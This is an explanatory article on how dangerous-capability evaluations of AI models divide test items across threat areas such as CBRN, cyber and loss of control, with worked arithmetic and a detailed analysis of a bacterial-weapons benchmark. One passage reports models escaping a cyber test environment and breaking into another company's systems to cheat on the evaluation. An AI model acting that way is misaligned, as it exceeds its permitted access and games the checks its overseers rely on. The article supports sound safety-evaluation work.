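# How to allocate test items across threat areas in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

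## What dangerous-capability evaluations test and why the mix of items matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help a person cause severe harm, or cause it by acting on its own. Examples of severe harm include an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on a power grid, or an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, usually before they release a model and often during training as well. Some government institutes and independent organisations run their own. No test covers everything, so its designers have to decide how many of the questions and tasks concern biology, how many concern hacking, and how to divide each of those subjects. These decisions can change the result even if the model stays the same.

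*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, many impressive skills are not dangerous. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a lone amateur, who still has no centrifuges, but it may be quite useful to a state that already has the engineers and the plant. Evaluation results can therefore be interpreted only in relation to a specific harm and a specific kind of actor.

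### Items, scores, thresholds and uplift

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model makes people better at repairing bicycles. An *item* is one scored unit of the test, such as a multiple-choice question about which spanner fits a pedal, or a two-hour task in which the model has to work out why the gears slip and write a repair plan. All the items together make up the *item set*. If the model passes 45 of the 60 items in a set, its *score* is 75%.

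A *threshold* is a level of capability at which somebody has promised to act. The bicycle shop might decide not to offer a model to customers without a safety check once the model can talk a beginner through rebuilding a brake. This threshold describes an ability rather than a test score, so someone still has to decide which scores count as evidence that the model has reached it, preferably before seeing the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early post by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, describes this as a goal the institute was still working towards.

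*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other tools available. Suppose 100 beginners try to repair a bicycle using a search engine, and another 100 try using a search engine and the model. If 30 of the first group and 45 of the second succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers often report uplift as a ratio of odds instead. In this example, the model raises the odds of success from 30:70 to 45:55, which multiplies them by about 1.9.

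How much uplift a model shows depends on the comparison group, and developers do not agree on which to use. METR, which evaluates frontier models, compared twelve developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. CSIS would compare with whatever the actor already has, which may well now include last year's model. A new model could show large uplift against the first two baselines and almost none against the third.

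### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers do most of the testing, since they have the model first and can test versions without safeguards. Government institutes can add knowledge that companies lack, such as sensitive information about who might attempt an attack and how. They can also check a company's claims without a commercial interest in the result. However, the AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

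Independent organisations are the remaining group. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November 2026. But their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they add little direct testing of dangerous capabilities.

Developers use the results to decide whether to continue developing a model and whether to deploy it. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches "High" capability in some area cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

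In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release, and the company was holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

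OpenAI based its August announcement on a single area. It didn't need to know how Astra had done on biology, and a good average over all areas would not have been reassuring.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

What an AI model can do is usually called its *capability*, and what it tends to do unasked is called its *propensity*. CSIS points out that either can be dangerous without the other, since an obedient model may help a malicious user and a disobedient one may be too weak to do damage.

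Capabilities and propensities call for different tests. To measure a capability, evaluators give the model tools, extra computing time and well-crafted prompts, and check whether it is underperforming on purpose. A clean success on a hard task is then strong evidence that the model can do it, even if it fails on most other attempts. To measure a propensity, they need to know how often a behaviour occurs under conditions like those of ordinary use. I see no sensible way to interpret the average of a 30% success rate on hacking tasks and a 30% rate of ignoring instructions.

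In July 2026, models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident showed both the capability to break into systems and a propensity to do so without being asked. A score on the cyber tasks would have measured only the capability.

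### The usual threat areas

A *threat area* is a broad kind of severe harm that evaluators test separately. The most convenient list comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission offers to developers as a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter, whose text is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models; its drafters had some five to fifteen companies in mind. Those that sign must always assess four risks:

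- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use such weapons.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation: distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

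These four are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in areas as broad as public health and fundamental rights. Loss of control differs from the other three because it combines capabilities, such as self-replication, with propensities, such as resisting a change of goals.

Developers' own lists overlap only partly with this one. The table compares the Code with four of the policies in METR's comparison. The last row is for anything outside the Code's four risks.

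| EU Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Biological and chemical | CBRN | Chemical and biological | CBRN |
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Cyber | Cybersecurity | Cyber offence |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Machine learning R&D; misalignment | none | none |
| Harmful manipulation | none | Harmful manipulation | none | Persuasion and manipulation |
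| Other | none | none | none | Unlawful discrimination at scale |

Of the twelve policies, eleven cover biological weapons or something close to them, and at least ten cover offensive cyber operations. Only two cover manipulation, which makes up a quarter of the EU's list. Six cover, under various names, automated AI research, in which a model speeds up the building of its successors. The Code includes it only as part of loss of control.

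Even a single company can work with two lists. The three areas in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leave out manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document for its legal duties, which covers all four of the EU's risks, and described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The choice of list therefore settles part of the allocation before anyone writes an item. A designer who gives every listed area an equal share of the items would give manipulation 25% of the test under one of OpenAI's documents and nothing under the other.

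### One model, two totals

A model that passes 80% of items in area A and 20% in area B would score 74% on a test with 90 items from A and 10 from B (72 + 2 passes out of 100). The same model would score 50% on a test with 50 items from each area (40 + 10 passes out of 100).

More generally, if *s* is the share of items that come from A, the total is 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.2 + 0.6*s*. Shifting ten percentage points of the test from B to A raises the total by six points, and the total can range from 20% to 80% depending on the mix. If the threshold for extra safeguards is a total of 60%, this model reaches it whenever at least two thirds of the items come from A.

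Comparisons between models suffer too. Add a second model that passes half the items in each area:

| Items from A | Items from B | Model with 80% in A, 20% in B | Model with 50% in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 74% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 26% | 50% |

The first model looks more dangerous, equally dangerous or less dangerous, depending on the mix.

I think evaluators should generally report a separate score for each threat area instead of combining them, because thresholds apply to single areas. If a score of 80% in area A is already alarming, nobody needs a combined score of 74% or 50%.

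But reporting each area separately does not solve the problem, because the score for a single area is itself a total. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another, and concluded that a low result in one is weak evidence of how much the model would help in the others. The arithmetic above applies unchanged if A and B are two kinds of cyber task. Evaluators can report these parts separately too, but each split leaves fewer items per part, and someone must eventually combine the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

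Biology offers a real case. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, in which AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. An evaluation made up of written work would report large uplift, and one made up of bench work might report none. (That trial is old by the standards of the field, and a non-significant effect is not proof of no effect, so it would be a mistake to treat bench work as permanently safe.)

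### Three meanings of "allocation"

The word "allocation" covers three decisions that people easily run together.

The designer chooses how many items each area receives and, separately, the *weight* of each area, meaning its share of the final score. In the 90-and-10 test, the designer can average the two area scores with equal weights. Half of 80% plus half of 20% is 50%, the same total as in the 50-and-50 test. Weights can therefore correct a total skewed by uneven item counts, but they don't add evidence about an area with few items. With ten items in B, one lucky pass moves the area's score from 20% to 30% and the weighted total from 50% to 55%, while one extra pass among the 90 items in A moves that total by about half a percentage point.

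The remaining decision is how much money and expert time each area gets, and item counts can be a poor guide to this. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that each of the 90 items in area A is a short question that takes an expert one hour to write and check, and each of the 10 in area B is a long task that takes 40 hours. Area A then has 90% of the items but about 18% of the work.

Testing methods differ in how much time and labor they take. The AI Security Institute described three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run and can cover many areas. A standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks. The most intensive tier, with full expert probing and sometimes uplift studies on human participants, can take several weeks. The institute considered it impractical to run human studies in every area of concern. It planned to start with the quicker tests everywhere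 and use the more intensive ones where those results were worrying, so the effort per area was not fixed in advance.

The official guidance leaves most of this open. The Future of Life Institute text of the Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate staff, computing power and time, with at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. Neither the measure on model evaluations nor its appendix sets a number of items or a weight for any risk. Google DeepMind (2025) designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity", but does not specify whether this applies to items, weights or hours. The AI Security Institute also chose its areas by potential for harm, but favoured those where government expertise helps and where others were not already doing the work. An evaluator can reasonably give a severe threat few or no items on that last ground,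 provided someone else is actually testing it.

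## Breaking a threat into parts that can be tested

"Biological weapons" is too broad a heading to write test items for. Before deciding how many items the area should get, a designer needs a description of who might attempt an attack, what stages the attempt would go through, and which steps would be essential. Security specialists call this description a *threat model*. A *content outline* turns the threat model into a test plan by listing the parts of the area and the share of the test that each part receives. Each part is a *cell*, such as one stage of an attack by one type of attacker.

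Two competent teams will divide the same threat into different parts, and how they divide it can determine where most of the test items go.

### Working backwards from a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to start with the decision the results will inform. The designer then describes the relevant threat models, narrows them to specific scenarios, identifies the capabilities that would make a critical difference to the attacker, and sets a threshold for each capability.

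In the running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. The official considers only the coming year and their own jurisdiction, so a country without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The official then narrows the concern to insiders, the developers who work at the facilities. Insiders can already program and know the facilities, so the test can skip general programming and research into the target from outside. They may not be able to get from one system to the others on the same network while still running malicious code. The threshold is met if the model writes code that does this and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

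Suppose the official later decides to worry about outside criminals as well. A simple outline for both attackers might look like this (the layout and the second column of attackers are an illustration, not part of the paper):

| Step | Insider | Outside criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | no items | items |
| Getting into the network | no items | items |
| Moving between systems | items | items |
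| Avoiding detection | items | items |
| Causing damage | items | items |

Two of the table's ten cells are empty on purpose. An insider gains little from help with getting in. If the "avoiding detection" cells were empty because nobody on the team knew how to write such items, that would be a *gap*, and a good score on the rest of the test would not be reassuring. Without a written outline, it is hard to tell a deliberate omission from a gap.

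Gekker and colleagues suggest choosing which steps to write items for by looking for three kinds of capability: bottlenecks for attackers, those that deal with the hardest parts of the work, and those that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. A step that every attacker can already manage fits none of these, however central it is to the attack.

An outline also helps designers remove irrelevant items. Several cyber evaluations have used challenges from CSAW, a long-running hacking competition. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these challenges test general computer science, such as searching for a path through a maze, and have little to do with security. A designer who has to assign every item to a cell would probably notice that the maze challenge doesn't fit in any of them.

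Within a critical capability, the paper recommends varying the items in whatever might affect performance (the type of software weakness, the context of the attack, the programming language), because models may improve at some of these sooner than at others. It also recommends some overlap between items, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't determine the conclusion. It gives no numbers for either. The designer also decides how broad a capability should be. Finding weaknesses in software can be one capability or a dozen, depending on whether the designer separates the types of weakness, and the paper recommends whatever division is efficient to test and fits the decision being made. This is sensible advice from practitioners, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

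### Three complaints about earlier biology tests

The *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework*, which covers only bacterial weapons, is a detailed attempt to write the outline before the test items. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) justify it in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* with three criticisms of earlier tests, particularly WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

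Their main complaint is that the questions are unconnected. A score of 25% understates the danger if the questions the model gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. Scores can also exaggerate improvement. If 10 or 20 questions draw on the same skill, a model that gets better at that skill appears to have improved at 10 or 20 things.

They also object that existing tests assume one level of attacker, usually a sophisticated one. A state weapons programme might want help with industrial production or with a new organism, while a small extremist cell would ask much more basic questions. They think it is a mistake to neglect the cell, because people with few skills are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm.

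An attacker also has to take steps that are not biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police. These choices interact with the biology, because a different agent may call for a different target or different precautions. The breakdown even includes the decision to attempt an attack, because access to a capable model might make someone more confident of success.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, adopts the principle that tasks should correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the results can together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This principle would address the first complaint. The Biothreat framework is meant to address all three.

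### From ten experts to 1,361 queries

The research team drafted a list of the parts of a bacterial attack and gave it to ten biosecurity experts, whose past and present employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and Johns Hopkins University. After revisions, the list had nine *categories*, such as acquisition and production, divided into 27 *elements*. The team called it a schema rather than a chain because attackers would often go back and revise earlier choices.

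The same ten experts then listed the *tasks* within each element that an attacker would have to do or would benefit from doing. The team asked for tasks that were specific to biological weapons and likely to stay relevant for at least five years. For each task, the experts recorded whether it was essential or merely helpful, whether it applied to all attacks or only some, whether it was technical or operational, and how much a language model might assist with it. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks.

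Next, 15 people (seven experts and eight others, such as graduate students with little or no technical background in biology) wrote *queries*, the questions an attacker might ask in order to complete a task. They produced 2,991, or about 26 per task. Researchers removed queries that were easy to answer without AI or impossible to understand, merged those that asked the same thing, and set aside those that belonged in a test about terrorism in general. They also held back some that were already worded like finished *prompts*, the exact text that an evaluator gives to a model. That left 1,361 queries, distributed as follows:

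| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Share of queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 13% | 12.1 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 7% | 13.0 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 10% | 16.6 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 20% | 11.6 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 20% | 13.4 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 8% | 11.3 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 13% | 11.4 |
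| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 2% | 6.0 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7% | 7.3 |
| All | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 100% | 11.6 |

### Why acquisition and production got 40% of the queries

Acquisition and production together hold 547 of the 1,361 queries, about 40%, while attack enhancement holds 30. No one estimated during the process how much harm each category could lead to, so these counts don't show that the experts considered acquisition and production much more dangerous.

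The number of queries in each category largely follows from the number of tasks, because of how the queries were written. Every task went to at least three writers, or to five if the experts thought AI could help with it extensively. The team encouraged each writer to produce roughly 5 to 15 queries per task, so a task with three writers would yield about 15 to 45 queries before the cuts, and one with five writers about 25 to 75. Across the nine categories, the number of tasks accounts for about 88% of the variation in the number of queries (a correlation of 0.94). Acquisition, for example, has 20.5% of both the tasks and the queries.

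The choice between three and five writers involved a judgement, since it gave extra attention to tasks where a model might be most useful. That is reasonable to consider, but it is a guess about uplift and does not account for severity. The experts' distinction between essential and merely helpful tasks did not affect the number of writers.

Suppose the experts had described one acquisition task as three smaller ones. Each would have gone to at least three writers. At the average of 11.6 surviving queries per task, acquisition would have gained about 23 queries, equal to most of attack enhancement's total, even though the threat would be the same. The true gain would be smaller because some of the new queries would have been duplicates. Combining several steps into one task would have the opposite effect.

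How finely a panel divides a subject may depend mostly on how well its members know it. The team asked the experts to begin with the elements they knew best and the tasks they considered most important. A panel with many microbiologists could easily list eight steps in growing a culture and two in choosing a target, while a panel of retired detectives might list more steps for choosing the target than for growing the culture.

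Acquisition may also have so many tasks because there are many ways to do it. The schema lists seven ways to obtain a bacterial sample, including already having it, and an attacker needs only one of them. If each way brings its own tasks, the category grows with the number of alternatives, even though a model that helped with just one might be dangerous enough. In production, an attacker generally has to complete most of the steps, but a task count treats these necessary steps the same as alternatives.

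The initial division into categories also affects how test items are allocated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a much shorter outline, apparently OpenAI's, with five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If every part received an equal share, acquisition would make up 20% of the test under this outline and 11% under the Biothreat framework. The shorter outline also has no separate stage for target selection or operational security.

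Ackerman and colleagues present the architecture as a map of what attackers would do and ask. A long list of queries is useful for that purpose, and they never claim that their query counts are weights. But if someone runs all the items and reports a single percentage, the counts act as weights. It is better to treat the queries as a pool, decide the share of each cell first, from estimates of harm or at least from an explicit judgement, and then draw items to match. Evaluators should also publish the resulting shares. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the number of prompts on each theme and their share of the dataset, for example 26 prompts (4.8%) on toxin engineering.

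Outsiders can see the Biothreat framework's task counts but not the tasks themselves. The team restricted the task list to vetted users because it might serve as a guide for attackers. This is a good reason, but most readers therefore can't check whether acquisition has 24 tasks because it is complicated or because somebody divided it finely. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a rival framework, criticises the Biothreat work for remaining centred on tasks and lacking an explicit scale of escalation. Such a scale could help if it distinguished tasks by how close they bring an attacker to serious harm, because a task's importance would then no longer depend on how many other tasks were listed in the same area.

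The cuts left attack enhancement and operational security with only 6.0 and 7.3 queries per task, while every other category had more than 11. This is most likely because the team removed queries about terrorism in general, which would affect these two categories most, although the paper doesn't report how many queries each category lost. If so, the team cut some of the non-biological material that it had criticized earlier tests for leaving out. It kept the removed queries for possible use in other tests, which would cover that material if evaluators also run them.

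### From 7,000 prompts to 1,010

Queries still have to be turned into test items. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered over 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing them online, exercises in which participants played attackers, and existing test sets. The team reduced these to 1,010, roughly one in seven, by removing duplicates, checking whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and applying general quality control.

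The uplift check tested whether someone using ordinary search tools could easily find the answer. Prompts stayed in if the information might not be on the web, if the question needed more analysis than a simple search could provide, if finding everything would take a long time, or if the search gave a wrong answer. So each category's share of the final set depends partly on how much information is already on the web. This makes sense for a test of uplift, but a step can be vital to an attack and still have few items.

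*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) then tested the set on one open model. The researchers withheld the model's name because publicising its performance might be hazardous. Fifteen experts rated the responses on accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept them, and how dangerous they would be if made public.

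In a set-up designed to keep refusals low, the model refused about 8% of the prompts. Its answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, but 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. About 10% of the responses reached the lower of two thresholds on all three measures, and 1% reached the higher one. The results were nearly the same, at 10.1% and 1.6%, for a combined score that also included novelty, likely acceptance and refusals. The paper concluded that the model currently posed a relatively low biological risk.

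They also reported that the results were similar across categories, and suggested that the developer of such a model should strengthen its safeguards everywhere instead of concentrating on a few areas. The paper gives only percentages for the categories, but it is possible to work out the underlying numbers from them:

| Category | Responses scored (inferred) | Reaching the lower threshold on the combined score |
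|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 173 | 15 (8.7%) |
| Target selection | 62 | 12 (19.4%) |
| Agent determination | 159 | 18 (11.3%) |
| Acquisition | 208 | 11 (5.3%) |
| Production | 318 | 29 (9.1%) |
| Weaponization | 119 | 15 (12.6%) |
| Delivery and execution | 142 | 22 (15.5%) |
| Attack enhancement | 18 | 1 (5.6%) |
| Operational security | 29 | 1 (3.4%) |
| All | 1,228 | 124 (10.1%) |

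The inferred total of 1,228 is consistent with the paper's figure of 124 responses above the threshold, but not with its statement that there were 942 responses to evaluate. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

If the inferred numbers are right, the finding of similar results is weaker than it sounds. The rate for attack enhancement is based on one dangerous response out of 18. A second would have doubled the rate to 11.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from almost zero to about 27%, so the pilot data are too few to establish whether this category is the safest or the most dangerous of the nine. Categories with more data do seem to differ. The rate for target selection is almost four times the rate for acquisition, and chance alone doesn't explain that gap very well.

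The balance between categories also shifted again. Production rose from 20% of the queries to 26% of the scored responses, while operational security fell from 7% to 2%. Production's larger share was unintended, and the shift probably came in part from how the team assembled the responses. It pooled two runs that used different bacteria and then removed duplicates, so only prompts that named a bacterium could count twice.

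None of this affected the total for this model. The plain average of the nine category rates is also 10.1%, because the high and low rates happen to cancel out. If every response about production had reached the threshold, the total would have jumped from 10% to 34%, but the same change for attack enhancement would have raised it only to 11.5%. A developer watching the total might have dismissed the smaller increase.

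### Adding the attacker

The Biothreat framework represents different attackers through the people who wrote the material. The eight non-experts stood in for attackers without technical training, and the later role-playing exercises used participants of differing abilities. But the pilot breaks down its results only by category and by the reason for including a prompt, so readers can't tell whether the 124 most worrying responses would help a beginner, a state laboratory or both. The taxonomy of biological evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also leaves out the type of attacker. It sorts evaluations by method and by domain.

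Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants evaluators to describe the attacker by six attributes, each divided into levels:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the domain
- organizational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time available

Evaluators would fix this profile before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose the attacker after seeing the results. For example, a model that gives excellent beginner's advice looks harmless if the evaluator decides that the real concern was always state programmes, which don't need that advice. Zhang also notes that cybersecurity already has well-known lists of what attackers do, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. These lists are useful sources for the stages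 in an outline, but experts compiled them from past behaviour and organised them by what attackers did rather than who they were.

The type of attacker can change the conclusion as well as the score. Zhang cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. A test based only on novices could not have settled that question.

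However, combining every attribute with every stage would produce too many cells to fill. Six attributes with just two levels each give 2⁶ = 64 possible attackers. Combining these with the 27 elements of the Biothreat schema gives 1,728 cells, far more than the 1,010 items in its dataset. Most cells would be empty, and many would describe attackers who don't exist, such as a group with no money and a large laboratory.

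In practice, evaluators choose one or a few profiles. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, gives a sample description of a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000 to spend. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that assumed a novice attacker and scored each written plan on 14 indicators across its stages, weighted by their importance to success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used four scenarios across the CBRN domains. Each scenario fixed the agent, attacker, objective and available resources, and participants had to plan every phase of the attack within those limits.

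Two attacker profiles, a novice group and a well-funded programme, would address much of the second complaint in the Biothreat paper. The 27 elements would then make 54 cells, or about 19 items per cell if the designer spread 1,010 items evenly. The designer would not need to write separate items for each attacker. Experts could mark every item as useful to one, both or neither, and evaluators could then report two results from the same run. Some items would matter only to the novices, and the counts would show whether any items tested what the programme lacked.

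### Routes that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the experts know how an attack would go. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who helped build the Biothreat framework had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases and their knowledge of the science. Real attackers may be more motivated to find an unusual route, and they only have to think of one thing that the panel missed. Ackerman and colleagues accept that such routes are always possible. They tried to reduce the problem by recruiting people who had assessed biological threats for governments or studied historical cases, and who probably know more about the subject than most attackers do.

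Adding items doesn't help when a route was never listed, because that route has no cell. A test with 10,000 prompts can miss it as completely as a test with 1,000. The framework's known omissions include viruses, specialised AI tools for designing proteins, and language models connected to automated laboratories. An evaluation that used the framework as its whole biology section would have no items on any of them.

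The paper says that a benchmark is not enough by itself and that developers should combine it with *red teaming*, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to misuse a model. Red teaming costs far more, so it can't replace the benchmark for routine testing of every new version, but it can find routes that are missing from the outline. The framework already used role-playing attackers as a source of prompts, but the team then had to link those prompts to tasks that the experts had listed. Red teamers need to be free to ignore the outline, and someone has to add a new task when they find a missing route. The hierarchy makes that fairly easy, since the team can revise the affected tasks and leave the rest alone.

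## Turning estimates of risk into weights

A content outline lists what to test, but someone still has to decide how much each part should count. Licensing boards have dealt with this problem for decades, since no exam can cover everything a nurse does at work. They survey nurses about what the work involves and which mistakes would be serious. AI evaluators can use much of the same reasoning, but they can't run the same survey, because very few people have attempted a biological attack and those few are unlikely to respond.

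### From survey answers to exam percentages

In a *practice analysis*, a licensing board lists the tasks of a profession and asks practitioners how often they do each one and how serious the consequences would be if somebody did it badly. The board then combines the two ratings and converts the results into percentages of the exam, usually with help from a panel of experts. (Exams for operators of American nuclear plants also use importance ratings.)

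*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook on testing, describes a licence as a requirement for entering a profession and certification as a sign of more advanced practice. When the board runs a survey for a licensing exam, it should therefore ask about the work of newly qualified people. Otherwise, the exam will contain many tasks that only senior specialists do. AI evaluators make the same choice when they pick an attacker profile.

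NCSBN, the association of nursing regulators that develops the NCLEX-RN exam for registered nurses in the United States, proposed a 2026 test plan with the same percentages as the 2023 plan (NCSBN, 2025). Management of care gets 15–21% of the items, and safety and infection prevention and control gets 10–16%. NCSBN gives ranges rather than claiming that one exact percentage is right, and these two ranges overlap at 15–16%.

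### Adding the ratings or multiplying them

Boards can combine the ratings in more than one way. Suppose nurses rate three tasks from 1 to 5 (the ratings are invented):

| Task | How often | How serious | Sum | Share by sum | Product | Share by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving medication | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 16 | 62% |
| Making beds | 5 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 5 | 19% |
| Resuscitating a patient | 1 | 5 | 6 | 30% | 5 | 19% |

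Adding the scores for frequency and severity can give a task a large share just because it is very common, even if mistakes hardly matter. Multiplying them favours tasks that score well on both, and sensibly gives no weight to a task that scores zero on either. A dangerous task that nobody in the profession does would get 0 + 5 = 5 points by addition, nearly as many as making beds, but 0 × 5 = 0 by multiplication.

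Frequency ratings aren't proportional to how often a task is done. The scales often run from yearly through monthly and weekly to daily, so each step multiplies the frequency by roughly 4 to 12. A nurse might make ten beds a day and resuscitate one patient a year. The first task is thousands of times as frequent as the second, but its rating is only five times as high.

Adding ratings makes sense when each step on the scale means a tenfold increase, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Medication's sum of 8 is two steps above resuscitation's 6, so medication mistakes do about 100 times as much expected harm. Yet a board that allocated items in proportion to the sums would give medication only a third more items than resuscitation. Rating scales compress large differences, which keeps the exam fairly balanced. An AI evaluator who replaces the ratings with real quantities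 loses that compression.

### A risk weight for AI

For AI, a natural *risk weight* for a threat area is the number of attempts per year, times the increase in the chance of success due to the model, times the harm per success:

weight = *N* × Δ*p* × *h*

Harm needs a common unit across areas, which is awkward when one area mostly costs money and another mostly kills people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act offer one possible exchange rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Treating the two limits as equally bad would value each death or serious injury at $20 million. The lawmakers didn't claim this equivalence, but an evaluation designer has to choose some figure and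 should publish it.

Anterola and colleagues use the same three quantities to translate companies' cyber thresholds into expected harm. In their most general version, they calculate the harm with AI and subtract the harm without it:

*N*₁ × *p*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀ × *h*₀

The longer formula accounts for the fact that a model may encourage more people to try, which the shorter formula misses. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success does 10 units of harm. If a model raises the success rate to 7%, the shorter formula gives a weight of 1,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 200. If the model also attracts enough new criminals to raise attempts to 1,500, annual harm goes from 1,000 × 0.05 × 10 = 500 to 1,500 × 0.07 × 10 = 1,050. The increase is 550, almost three times what the shorter formula gives. The shorter formula is fine for a first pass, but the longer one is better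 when a designer expects a model to attract new attackers.

A more basic problem with both versions is that the designer needs to know the increase in the chance of success before writing the test, and that increase is a large part of what the evaluation is supposed to find out. It makes more sense to estimate the increase for a hypothetical model that has just reached the threshold, since the test is meant to show whether the new model is that capable. The figure from the previous model is less suitable because that model may have added almost nothing.

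### 500 items and three areas

Suppose a designer has 500 items to distribute between three areas. All the estimates in this table are invented:

| Area | Attempts per year | Increase in chance of success | Harm per success | Weight | Items in strict proportion | Items with a floor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 480 | 368 |
| Cyber | 1,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 200 | 19 | 72 |
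| Chemical | 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 60 |

The weights add up to 5,204, and biology accounts for 96% of that. Allocating items in strict proportion gives biology about 480 items, cyber 19 and chemical none, with one item left over from rounding. The test would then provide no information about chemical weapons, even though the designer believes that the model adds some risk there.

A *floor* prevents this. The designer first gives each area 60 items (180 in total), then distributes the other 320 in proportion to the weights. Biology gets about 368, cyber 72 and chemical 60. Alternatively, the designer could allocate all 500 items in proportion to the weights and then top up only the areas that fall below 60. Cyber and chemical would then both get 60 and biology 380, although cyber has 50 times the weight of chemical. The choice makes little difference here, but the designer should write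 down the method before anyone sees the numbers.

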